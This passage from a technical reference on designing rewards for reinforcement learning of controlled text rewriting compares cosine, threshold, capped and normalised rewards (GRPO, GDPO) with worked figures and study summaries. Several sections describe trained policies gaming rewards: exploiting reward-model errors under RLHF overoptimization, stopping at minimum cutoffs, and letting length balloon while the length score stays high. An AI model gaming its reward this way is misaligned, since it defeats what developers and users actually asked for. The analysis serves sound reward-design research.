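The table compares the repairs for the request (0.6, −0.2), using values calculated for this reference. "Tiny" is a change one twentieth the size of the request, and "too far" is one and a half times its size, both in exactly the right direction. "Sideways" is a change of (0.8, 0.4), which makes all the requested progress but also moves just as far at right angles to the request. A change that matches the request exactly scores 1 in every row.

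| Reward | Tiny | Too far | Sideways | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | any length will do |
| Inner product / ‖t‖² | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.00 | rewards overshoot |
| Cosine × length, capped at the request | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.71 | overshoot is free |
| Cosine, but 0 below half the requested length | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | policy can stop at the minimum |
| Cosine − relative length error | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.29 | rewards length in wrong directions |
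| Progress, capped at 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | ignores side effects |
| Max-cosine | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.50 | small side effects cost little |

The capped length works well with a penalty on movement. Each unit of movement in the right direction adds 1/‖t‖ to the reward up to the requested length, and further movement adds nothing. With the earlier penalty of 0.5‖a‖², for any request shorter than 1, moving closer to the target always adds more reward than penalty. Moving past the target only increases the penalty, so the best length is the one requested. With the uncapped inner product in the table, the policy would move two and a half times as far as requested when the request has length 0.63.

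A minimum length gives the designer direct control, but the reward gives the policy no incentive to exceed it. Setting the minimum at the full requested length would fix that but weaken the training signal. In the Gaussian model with sigma = 0.2, 29% of the reference policy's changes are at least half as long as this request, but only one in 150 is as long as the whole request, and the rest would score zero whatever their direction.

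Subtracting a length error from the cosine has the same weakness as the tutorial's sum, because a policy can earn one part of the reward without the other. A change of the requested length at right angles to the request has a cosine of 0 and no length error, so it scores 0. A tiny step in the right direction has a cosine of 1 and a relative length error of almost 1, so it also scores about 0. A policy that has learned only the direction can therefore get about the same reward as one that has learned only the amount.

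Progress, the fraction of the request achieved, combines direction and amount in a single number. What it misses is side effects, which increased under Chang and colleagues' miscalibration-only reward. A designer can add a penalty for movement at right angles to the request:

R = −(1 − p)² − w (s / ‖t‖)²

where p is the progress and s is now the length of the sideways movement. With w = 1, this is the squared distance to the target divided by ‖t‖². A larger w makes side effects more expensive relative to errors in the amount, which plain squared distance doesn't allow.

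Dividing by the length of the request gives small requests more weight in training, as it did with miscalibration. Most of the repairs in the table share this drawback. A request for no change has zero length, so the division is undefined and the request needs a separate rule.

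## Per-dimension thresholds

A threshold reward with a tolerance for each attribute can handle a request for no change without a special rule. For example, "keep the text the same length" becomes a check that the length score stays within a tolerance of its starting value. But each check either passes or fails, so the reward is flat except at the cutoff. This affects where a trained policy stops, and sometimes whether it learns at all.

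### Testing one attribute and combining several

A designer can check an attribute with the sign test, a tolerance band around its target, or a minimum amount of movement in the requested direction.

If the user asks for 0.6 more formality, the sign test accepts any increase, so a policy only has to match the sign of the request. A minimum level of 0.4 accepts any increase of 0.4 or more, and a band with a tolerance of 0.2 accepts increases from 0.4 to 0.8. No output can pass the sign test when the requested change is zero, because the product of the requested and actual changes is then always zero.

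A fixed tolerance can be too loose for small requested changes. With a tolerance of 0.2 on each attribute, a change of (0.4, 0) satisfies the request (0.6, −0.2), even though reading difficulty is unchanged. That result would fail if the tolerance were half the requested change, but this tolerance is zero when the request is for no change. The turning penalty in *STEP* uses the larger of a fixed tolerance and half the command, which handles both cases, but no movement still passes when the command is very small.

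The designer also has to choose how to combine the tests. An output that passes three of four tests earns three quarters of the reward if each attribute is credited separately, but nothing if the reward requires passing all four. Separate credit lets a policy give up on one difficult attribute and still score well. Requiring every test to pass prevents this, but the reward is then always zero if no output can meet all the cutoffs together.

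### Where a policy stops

Suppose formality has to rise by at least 0.4, passing earns a reward of 1, and a change of size a incurs a penalty of 0.5a², as in the earlier examples. A policy with exact control does best by stopping at 0.4. Continuing to the user's real target of 0.6 would add 0.10 to the penalty without increasing the reward for passing.

An imprecise policy needs a safety margin. If its results vary around its aim with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best aim is 0.52, which passes 99% of the time (calculated for this reference). The margin depends on the policy's precision and the penalty for movement, not on the target, so a policy that becomes more precise during training will move its aim back towards the cutoff.

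Without a penalty for movement, all changes that pass the thresholds get the same reward, so which one the policy makes depends on its earlier tendencies. This is why the average increase in the Gaussian model was only 0.47. All failing changes also get the same reward, so a policy that can't pass isn't rewarded for getting closer.

An attribute without a test has no effect on the reward. If nothing checks length, a rewrite can double the length of a text without lowering its reward. The policy has no incentive to do this, but it may happen as a by-product. For example, suppose formality and reading difficulty have a correlation of 0.6 in the Gaussian model, and the reward tests only formality, with the band from 0.4 to 0.8. At low beta, reading difficulty then rises by 0.28 on average (also calculated for this reference).

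### When every sample gets the same score

GRPO gets no signal from a group whose outputs all score the same, as with the narrow tolerance box in the Gaussian model. How often this happens depends on the pass rate.

Suppose a request has four attributes, and the policy passes each test 30% of the time, independently of the others. About 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8% of outputs pass all four. In a group of 16, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.992¹⁶, or about 12%. The other 88% of groups provide no learning signal. A group would need about 280 outputs to have a 90% chance of containing a success.

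The next table gives the share of groups of 16 that contain both successes and failures under an all-pass reward, calculated for this reference.

| Pass rate per attribute | All four pass | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 50% | 6% | 64% |
| 70% | 24% | 99% |
| 90% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 96% | 47% |

The signal is weak at the start of training, strong in the middle, and weak again once nearly everything passes. Giving credit for each attribute fixes the weak signal at the start, because at a 30% pass rate the chance that all 16 outputs in a group pass the same number of tests is less than one in a million. The signal is still weak near the end, because at a 99% pass rate about half of the groups consist entirely of perfect scores.

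When only one output in a group earns the all-pass reward, GRPO reinforces that output strongly. Its advantage, which is the reward after normalisation, is 3.75, and each failure gets −0.25. An output that passed three tests gets the same advantage as one that passed none, so training makes near misses less likely along with complete failures.

Razin and colleagues documented the underlying problem in 2024 with older models, GPT-2 and T5. Their rewards were text metrics and learned scorers, so graded rewards can also produce near-ties. For prompts from a question-answering dataset, they measured how much the rewards of sampled outputs varied before training. This spread had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning later changed a prompt's average reward, but only 0.05 with the change under supervised fine-tuning. So prompts with little spread could be learned, but reinforcement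 learning in particular made little progress on them.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam don't fix this. As Razin and colleagues explain, Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt whose outputs all score alike still contributes almost nothing to that gradient.

### Several tests in one group

Even when the reward gives credit for each attribute, GRPO loses some of the information in the scores. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two outputs, each scored on two tests. If the first output passes neither test and the second passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second output passes both tests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes the size of the gap between them.

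GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before rescaling, the sums are ±0.71 when one output passes one more test than the other, and ±1.41 when it passes two more.

GDPO produces no signal when there are two equally weighted tests and every output passes exactly one. The results on one test are then the results on the other with passes and failures swapped, so the normalised values are equal and opposite and sum to zero. Liu and colleagues also state that GDPO recovers a signal when outputs tie by passing different tests, but this is wrong for their own example, in which three outputs have results (1, 1, 0) on one test and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With three or more tests, such a tie can produce a signal, which favours outputs that passed a test few others passed.

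GDPO also changes how much each attribute counts. If a share p of outputs pass a test, the gap between passing and failing after normalisation is about 1 / √(p(1 − p)). This gap is 2.0 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at either 5% or 95%, so tests that the policy rarely passes and tests that it almost always passes gain equal weight. GDPO does not help an all-pass reward, because that reward is already a single number.

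Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must call outside programs in a fixed format. The format reward was pass-or-fail, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
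| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division keeps the difference between passing one test and passing two, but here the model never learned the format, possibly because a pass on format adds only 1 while correctness can vary by 6. When all outputs in a group are equally correct, dividing by the spread enlarges the difference in format, which otherwise stays small. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives a related reason for using GDPO: summing the rewards first can let those that vary most dominate. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses GDPO to optimise several properties of a molecule at once.

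In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another, much easier to earn, for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. After about 400 steps of GRPO, the longest responses became much longer, even though the length score stayed near its maximum. This is possible because a response far over the limit loses no more reward than one slightly over it.

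Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference for a model with 7 billion parameters. Gating, which gives the length reward only to correct answers, worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. It also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before training. For a designer who knows which attribute matters most, gating is a compromise between rewarding each attribute separately and giving a reward only when all of them pass.

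### Where hard thresholds beat gradual rewards

Despite these problems, two experiments found that a reward that rises steadily towards the target was the riskier choice, although neither used a separate threshold for each attribute.

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. The reward at each step was 0 if the object was within a set distance of the target and −1 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never gets the object that close, so nearly every episode has a reward of −1 at every step.

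They solved this by relabelling failures. After an episode in which the box ended up in the wrong place, the algorithm stores a second copy of the episode with that place as the goal. The copy contains a success, so the policy can learn from it how to reach at least one position. The arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling, while the same algorithm solved none without it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the threshold with several rewards based on the distance between object and target. No agent trained on these rewards solved any task, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't help either.

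They suggest two reasons. The distance reward differs from the real criterion, which is whether the object is close enough at the end. It also punishes early attempts that push the box the wrong way, and some of their policies learned not to touch the box at all. Some policies in earlier sections also changed very little, but here the cause was a distance reward.

These results support thresholds combined with relabelling, since the threshold failed without it. They also depend on the task. The distance between box and target doesn't change until the arm touches the box, so the distance reward, like the threshold reward, is flat for much of early training. In text rewriting, by contrast, almost any edit changes the scores. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that successful shaped rewards for manipulation tasks were usually more complicated than theirs. The distance reward also worked well for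 Nachum and colleagues' simulated ant.

A toy task in the same paper comes closer to a vector-valued target. An agent flips one bit of a string at a time to match a target string, which amounts to an all-pass test with one attribute per bit. The agent could solve strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. But according to the paper, a negative squared distance reward also solves this task. For bits, the squared distance is the number of wrong bits, so this reward gives credit for each attribute separately.

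In principle, a text rewriter could also use relabelling. A rewrite that added 0.1 formality when the user wanted 0.6 is a good answer to a request for 0.1. But relabelling needs an algorithm that can learn from outputs produced for a different request, and standard GRPO learns from fresh samples for the current prompt.

The other experiment, in *Learning with AMIGO* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020), uses a "teacher" network to set goals for a "student" that explores a grid of rooms, doors and keys. The teacher's reward is +0.7 if the student reaches the goal in at least t\* steps, and −0.3 if the student takes fewer steps or never gets there. Whenever the student succeeds ten times in a row on goals that take more than t\* steps, t\* goes up by one, so the goals become harder.

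Campero and colleagues compared this threshold with two gradual rewards that peak at t\*, one based on a bell curve and one that rises linearly to t\* and then decays exponentially. With the threshold, the system learned to earn reward in all six environments, though only one run of five succeeded in the hardest. With the bell-curve reward, it learned to do so only in the two easiest, taking 320 million and 60 million steps, compared with 7 million and 8 million with the threshold. With the linear-exponential reward, it did not learn to do so in any of the environments.

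The threshold and gradual rewards differ in more than the sharpness of the cutoff. The threshold gives full reward to any reachable goal that takes t\* steps or more, while both gradual rewards fall again for harder goals. The straight-line version also gives some reward for very easy goals and no penalty for impossible ones. A fairer test would have used a gradual reward that levels off above t\*. The experiment also used only one attribute, the student's step count, so it provides little evidence about combining several.

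### Softening the cutoff

The case against hard thresholds is clearest when the scorer is uncertain. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a model called StruPO to edit people's prompts for image generators. The edited prompt should produce a better-looking picture without losing anything the user asked for. To check that nothing is lost, they list the objects and relations in the original prompt, such as a gold crown or a cat on a chair. Other models then rate their confidence that each item appears in the picture.

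A hard reward would count the items whose confidence exceeds a cutoff u. Ye and colleagues object that a small change in confidence near u can flip an item from fail to pass, while a large improvement that stays on one side of u earns nothing. With a cutoff of 0.5, an item that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 earns full credit, while one that moves from 0.05 to 0.45 earns none.

They compare this hard reward with a soft one, the average confidence over all K items. If the confidence in one item changes by 0.02, the soft reward changes by 0.02 / K, but the hard reward can change by 1 / K. They prove that, for a fixed edit, the soft reward limits how much a change in confidence can alter the edit's contribution to the gradient. No such limit exists for the hard reward. In an example with one item, the confidence is uniformly distributed within δ of the cutoff. The hard reward then has a variance of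 1/4 however small δ is, while the soft reward has a variance of δ² / 3. For δ = 0.05, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.03.

The reward they train on uses the logarithm of each confidence p:

φ(p) = log(max(p, η)), clipped to a fixed range

where η is a small positive floor. StruPO's reward for preserving content is the average of φ over all items. Because of the logarithm, raising a confidence from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, so the neglected items get the most attention. Adding logarithms is also equivalent to taking the logarithm of a product. Apart from the clipping, the reward is therefore a gradual version of all-pass, in which one very low confidence pulls down the whole score. Below the floor it is flat again, like a hard threshold.

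GRPO weakens the stability argument because the proof concerns rewards before GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose four edits score 0.499, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501. Their advantages are then about −1.2, 0, 0 and 1.2, as large as if the edits really differed in quality. A hard reward would often give all four the same score, which would produce no update. Ye and colleagues reduce this noise by generating three pictures for each edit and averaging their rewards.

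On 2,000 test prompts, StruPO's pictures contained 69.6% of the requested relations, compared with 61.7% for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. Human judges found its pictures more faithful than those of Promptist, an earlier prompt editor, for 36% of prompts and less faithful for 27%. On prompts from a different source, VisualPrompter preserved relations better than StruPO (76.0% against 66.6%) but made the pictures less attractive.

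Removing the reward for preserving content lowered StruPO's score on relations to 61.1%, so this reward matters. But Ye and colleagues didn't train a version with a hard cutoff, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the softening contributed.

For numerical attributes, a common soft threshold is the S-shaped logistic curve

R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − c) / w))

where c is the cutoff and w sets the width of the transition. With c = 0.4 and w = 0.05, an increase of 0.3 scores 0.12, an increase of 0.4 scores 0.5 and an increase of 0.5 scores 0.88. Under the earlier cost of 0.5a², even a policy with exact control would now go on to 0.57 before stopping (calculated for this reference). The designer has to choose w with the same care as the width of a kernel. If it is too small, the reward is nearly a hard threshold, and if it is too large, the cutoff hardly matters.

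### Capping a reward where it stops tracking quality

In the examples so far, the cutoff marks what the user wants, but it can also mark the point beyond which a scorer is no longer reliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train reward models to predict human judgements and then train a language model to score well on them. Pushing the score too high can make the output worse, because the language model starts to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

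Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, study this problem for rewards with several components, each measuring a different aspect of quality. They look for the level at which each component stops being a useful guide, and train the policy not to exceed it. Correlation between the components significantly affects these levels, so a designer who measures each component's level separately may get the wrong values for training on all of them together.

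Moskovitz and colleagues give each component a weight that changes during training, known in constrained optimisation as a Lagrange multiplier. Such a weight generally grows while the policy violates a limit and shrinks once the policy satisfies it. Because the method keeps the scores rather than replacing them with pass-or-fail tests, the policy still gets a graded signal from each output and avoids the zero-signal problem of a hard threshold.

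A constraint of this kind normally applies to the policy's average score, not to each output. If the limit is 0.6, a policy that scores 0.2 on half its outputs and 1.0 on the other half meets it exactly. A tolerance band of 0.2 around 0.6 would reject all of those outputs. Meeting the target on average may not be enough for a user who receives a single rewrite.

Finding the limits can take several training runs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses constrained training as a comparison method, with one learned reward model in place of the original's several rule-based rewards. To find the limit, its researchers train policies on the reward model without a KL penalty and plot the results against a more trusted "gold" scorer. They repeat this several times and choose the most cautious limit. Moskovitz and colleagues also describe how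 to search for the limits during a single training run.

Both approaches need some independent measure of quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes other ways to limit the damage from an imperfect scorer, including stopping training early and keeping the policy closer to its reference. Fixed formulas for text attributes can have the same weakness as learned scorers. For example, a requested reading grade may be within the formula's range but so low that shortening sentences and words further no longer makes the text easier to read.

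## Policies that match only the signs of the target

A policy can pass the sign test by learning only which way each attribute should move. The simplest such policy always moves each attribute by the same amount in the requested direction, so it makes the same edit for "slightly more formal" and "much more formal". Most other rewards depend on the size of the requested changes, but this policy scores well on them too.

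### What a fixed step earns

For the request (0.6, −0.2), a policy with a fixed step of 0.4 achieves (0.4, −0.4). This is rewrite B from the earlier example, which scored well on most of the rewards and removes 80% of the squared distance to the target. The policy would make the same change if the user asked for (0.2, −0.6).

In general, the cosine between a target t and its sign vector (the list of +1s and −1s with the same signs) is

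(|t₁| + … + |t_d|) / (√d ‖t‖)

where d is the number of attributes. The size of the step cancels out. With two attributes, the target is never more than 45 degrees from its sign vector, so the cosine is at least 0.71.

To find the average, draw each coordinate of t from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, which makes every direction equally likely. Length and direction are then independent, so the average of |tᵢ| / ‖t‖ is the average of |tᵢ| divided by the average of ‖t‖. These two averages are

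√(2/π) and √2 Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2)

where π is the number 3.14… and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Adding up the d equal terms and dividing by √d gives

expected cosine = √d Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d+1)/2))

This is 0.90 for two attributes, 0.87 for three and 0.85 for four, and approaches 0.80 as d grows. These figures, and any others in this section without a named source, were calculated for this reference.

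The cosine is lowest when one attribute dominates the request. It is 0.69 for (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and falls towards 1/√d, which is 0.5 for d = 4, as the three small changes shrink.

Under squared distance, the best fixed step is the average size of a requested change. The share of the squared error that it removes is

(average of |tᵢ|)² / (average of tᵢ²)

This is 64% for Gaussian targets. If sizes are uniform between 0.1 and 0.7, the range that Chang and colleagues used, the best step is 0.4 and removes 84%. The table uses the same range, with three attributes.

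| Reward | No change | Right signs, fixed step of 0.4 | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test, per attribute | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine | undefined | 0.94 | 1 |
| Share of squared error removed | 0 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Within 0.2, per attribute | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Within 0.2 on all three | 0.005 | 0.30 | 1 |

Sign-only matching misses most of the available reward only under the all-pass threshold. Under the inner-product reward, it can even be the best policy. If no attribute can move by more than m, the highest possible inner product is m × (|t₁| + … + |t_d|), where tᵢ is the requested change in attribute i. The policy earns this maximum by moving every attribute by m in the requested direction, however small the requested change.

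### Why the remaining reward is hard to learn

Under squared distance, with sizes between 0.1 and 0.7, replacing the fixed step with the exact amount gains 0.03 per attribute. Correcting a wrong sign gains 0.64 on average, about twenty times as much.

While some outputs still have the wrong sign, differences in amount can have little effect on training. Suppose the request is 0.6 and most outputs achieve 0.4, but one in ten achieves −0.4. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.29. An output that achieves 0.5 instead of 0.4 gains 0.03, only a tenth of that, so GRPO barely favours it. Once all the signs are right, the standard deviation shrinks and the same gain counts for more, but so does noise in the scores. If the scorer's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the reward for an output at 0.4 varies by about 0.04, more than the gain.

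Some scorers also measure amounts only coarsely. According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), Licht and colleagues (2025) found that language models asked to rate texts on a scale cluster their ratings around a few values. Two rewrites that differ moderately in formality could then get the same score.

Once every output in a group has the right signs, the policy learns nothing more from the sign test. Only the KL term then affects the policy, as *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for GRPO. This term pulls the amounts towards those of the reference policy.

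The amounts can also be obscured in the prompt if it describes them in words, as Chang and colleagues' prompts did. In principle this loses little, because a policy that learned the average amount for each of their three wordings would remove 97% of the squared error, compared with 84% for signs alone. But the model can achieve this only if it responds differently to each wording.

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested this with numbers instead of text. Claude Haiku 4.5 received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the share of time. Ten degree words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, while "moderately" led to 45%. When the prompt gave a current share of 75%, all ten words led to 80%. The model reproduced exact numbers perfectly when the prompt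 contained them, so it lost the distinctions when interpreting the words.

Putting a number in the prompt isn't enough to control style, because the model also has to know what a formality of 2 out of 7 looks like. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B such settings and had another model rate the results on the same scale. Raising the requested setting by one point raised the rating by only 0.32 points on average.

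Their own method doubled this to 0.61 without any training. At each token, it compares the model's probabilities with and without the style phrase and multiplies the difference by the user's slider setting. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, and both figures would be too low if it avoided scores at the ends of the scale.

### How well models control amounts in text

*Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark with ten levels each of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. Conciseness was measured by word count. For the other four attributes, GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, and an Elo system like the one used in chess turned its choices into ratings. A model did well if its average ratings rose in even steps across the ten levels.

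The choice of words had a large effect on error. Zhou and colleagues searched for the ten phrases that gave each model the most even steps. GPT-4's error on formality was 0.73 with its tailored phrases, compared with 1.75 with a fixed list running from "extremely not" to "extremely". The best phrases also differed between models. For example, the phrase for level 3 formality was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama-2-70B.

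Controlling the levels of two attributes at once is often harder than controlling one. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models for one of five levels of an attribute and measured how well the order of the results matched the order of the requests. For clarity in stories, Gemma-3-12B's rank correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also specified a level of politeness. Qwen3-14B's correlation for humour fell only from 0.92 to 0.90 when the prompt added persuasiveness. Rank correlation can't show whether a model varies an attribute enough, because a model that uses only a tenth of the range still scores 1 if the order is right.

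Readers notice differences in amount. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) varied the strength of a method that steers a model's emotional tone. Human ratings of disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and those of fear from 0.85 to 4.80, though those of surprise hardly changed.

### Training on intensity instead of polarity

Earlier reinforcement learning for style transfer often rewarded only the right polarity, such as positive rather than negative. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) instead reward the right level, using four levels of readability for news summaries and five levels of sentiment for restaurant reviews.

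They start with supervised training of a small model, flan-t5-large, on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini, keeping only those that a classifier places at the requested level. They then apply PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with three rewards:

- The sentence reward is a bell-shaped kernel around the target readability score, or a classifier's probability for the target star rating.
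- The vocabulary reward measures how much more the text's word frequencies resemble those of the target level than those of the other levels.
- The consistency reward measures how well the rewrite keeps the original meaning.

The full version gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows average readability on the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text. The target in each column heading is the midpoint of that level's range.

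| Model | Elementary (90) | Middle school (70) | High school (50) | College (20) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 71.0 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 47.4 | 15.44 |
| Supervised training | 74.0 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 32.3 | 8.81 |
| Then PPO, sentence reward | 78.8 | 65.3 | 50.7 | 28.9 | 6.39 |
| Then PPO, vocabulary reward | 80.0 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 25.7 | 5.55 |
| Then PPO, both | 78.9 | 65.3 | 50.9 | 26.7 | 5.86 |

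All three PPO versions also use the consistency reward. The requests span 70 points, but GPT-4o-mini's averages span only 24. The averages span 42 points after supervised training and 54 after PPO with the vocabulary reward. The comparison puts GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage because its prompt named the level but gave no score or description.

Surprisingly, the vocabulary reward did best, even though the sentence reward is computed directly from the readability score. The vocabulary reward may have done better because it compares the levels with each other, so a text that would suit two neighbouring levels equally well can't score highly for either.

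For sentiment, PPO made almost no difference. The average gap was 0.223 stars after supervised training and 0.219 after PPO with the sentence reward. The paper also gives 0.219 for the version with both rewards, but that figure includes an arithmetic error for "very positive" texts. The corrected figure is 0.224.

These gaps also understate the errors in individual texts, because Gu and colleagues average the scores before comparing them with the target. Under the full reward, the average score for reviews meant to be "positive" was only 0.15 stars from the target, but the classifier judged 1,916 of these reviews to be "very positive". Reviews that were too negative offset them in the average.

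Gu and colleagues didn't train a model on polarity alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much an intensity reward improves on a polarity reward. Comparing the two would directly test whether a sign-based reward produces policies that match only the target's signs.

### When every request has the same sign

Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote advanced Russian texts for learners at levels A1 (beginner), A2 and B1 (intermediate). All three levels require simpler text, so the signs of the targets are the same and only the amount of simplification distinguishes them.

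They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. A learned scorer rated each candidate's difficulty, and the researchers tried several rules for turning these ratings into pairs:

- The distance rule prefers the candidate closest to the middle of the target level and rejects the furthest, whichever side it is on.
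- The directional rule prefers the simplest candidate for A1 and the most complex for B1, and uses the distance rule for A2.
- The balanced rule is like the directional rule, but for B1 it rejects some candidates for being too simple and others for being too complex.

The table shows the percentage of science texts that the scorer placed at the requested level.

| Training | A1 | A2 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
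| None | 8.5 | 50.5 | 73.7 |
| Distance rule | 8.8 | 46.8 | 73.9 |
| Directional rule | 73.1 | 71.8 | 9.8 |
| Balanced rule | 73.4 | 66.8 | 59.0 |
| Balanced rule, with science texts added | 100.0 | 96.0 | 81.1 |

The directional rule made the B1 texts far too complex, much as an inner-product reward leads to overshooting. Rejecting errors on both sides of the target largely fixed this.

The failure of the distance rule is harder to explain, so it is weak evidence against distance rewards. Mustakova and Sorokin attribute it to the rule ignoring whether the rejected text was too simple or too complex. But the rejected text was the more complex one in 98.8% of the distance rule's A1 pairs and 100% of the directional rule's, and the A1 results were still completely different. Either the pairs for other levels interfered or something else went wrong in that run.

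The same scorer built the training pairs and graded the results, and its error on test texts averaged half a level. A human check of the best model was encouraging but relied on one annotator, who judged that 45 of 60 texts matched the target level in grammar.

### The nearest measurement of sign-only matching

A literature search for this reference found no study that directly measures whether a trained policy matches only the signs of its target. The closest result is in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (Kim and Khalid, 2026). Kim and Khalid trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to reply with a requested valence (how pleasant the tone is) and arousal (how activated it is), each from −1 to 1. For each request, they sampled several replies from the original model and labeled those closer to the target as preferred.

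They then varied the requested valence from −1 to 1 and measured the valence produced. The correlation between the two was 0.94, but the slope was only 0.26, where exact control would give 1. A request for 1 produced about 0.19. For arousal, the slope was 0.13. Scores from a second scorer not used in training showed the same shortfall.

Kim and Khalid describe this as getting the sign right while the magnitude collapses. It could also be a scaled-down version of correct behaviour, with small requests producing even smaller changes. The correlation doesn't distinguish the two, because a policy with a fixed step would have a correlation of 0.87 if the requests were spread finely and evenly over the range, and 0.95 with only five evenly spaced requests, including one for zero. But Kim and Khalid also describe the curve of results as ordered but shallow, which suggests that the requested amounts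 still had some influence.

They trace the shortfall to the replies available for training. Even the most extreme reply sampled for each prompt had an average absolute valence of only about 0.22, so DPO had no strongly emotional replies to prefer. Most of the training targets were also close to neutral. Spreading the targets evenly over the range raised the slope for valence to 0.33. Also sampling more replies, at a higher temperature to make them more varied, raised it to 0.40. The slope for arousal improved little and varied widely between runs. The scorer was less accurate for arousal, which may explain some of this variation.

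### Making the amount matter

A designer can start by choosing requests on which a policy that matches only the signs scores lower. If the requested sizes are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.7, a fixed step with the correct sign removes 84% of the squared error. If half the requests are for 0.1 and half for 0.7, a fixed step removes only 64%. Requests that combine one large change with several small ones also lower the policy's cosine similarity to the target.

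Requests can also come in matched pairs that differ only in amount, such as (0.6, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) for the same text. *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026), a test of emotion in generated video, has 224 pairs of prompts that are identical except for the words for intensity. In training, a reward could compare the two results:

R = −‖(a − a′) − (t − t′)‖²

where a and a′ are the achieved changes for the requests t and t′. A sign-only policy makes the same change for both, so it scores −0.16 on this pair, no better than a policy that changes nothing. The reward ignores any error that both results share. For example, it gives full marks for (0.9, −0.2) and (0.5, −0.2), which both overshoot by 0.3. It therefore has to supplement the ordinary distance reward, and it is also noisier, since it contains the scoring errors of two outputs.

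Finer levels help when the reward or the prompt uses categories. *Speaking at the Right Level* (2025) trains a model with GRPO to answer health misinformation and rewards a readability score within a range, such as 80 to 100 for readers with low literacy. A policy can't learn the difference between 82 and 98 from this reward. Dividing the sizes from 0.1 to 0.7 into k equal levels, and moving by the midpoint of each, leaves 1/k² of the squared error that a fixed step leaves. Two levels remove 96% of the original squared error and three remove 98%, so a few levels are enough if the model can tell them apart.

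Tightening a tolerance also reduces the reward for the fixed step. With a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.2, a step of 0.4 passes on any given attribute a third of the time and on all three only 4% of the time. But early in training, tighter tolerances make successes rarer for every other policy.

Another option is to give separate credit for size, with one reward for the sign of each attribute and another for the amount:

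R_size = −(|aᵢ| − |tᵢ|)²

Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, would then keep wrong signs from masking differences in size. In the earlier group with one wrong sign in ten, moving from 0.4 to 0.5 gained a tenth of a standard deviation. If the sizes vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same move gains about 0.7 of a standard deviation in the size reward. An output that moves the right distance in the wrong direction also earns full credit for size, so the sign reward needs enough weight to offset that credit. Separate normalisation would also amplify scorer noise.

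None of the studies above tests the paired reward or separate credit for size. Both methods can reinforce only amounts of change that the policy produces. A policy whose samples all move by about 0.4 would first need more varied sampling or worked examples of small and large changes.

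## Targets that conflict or cannot be reached

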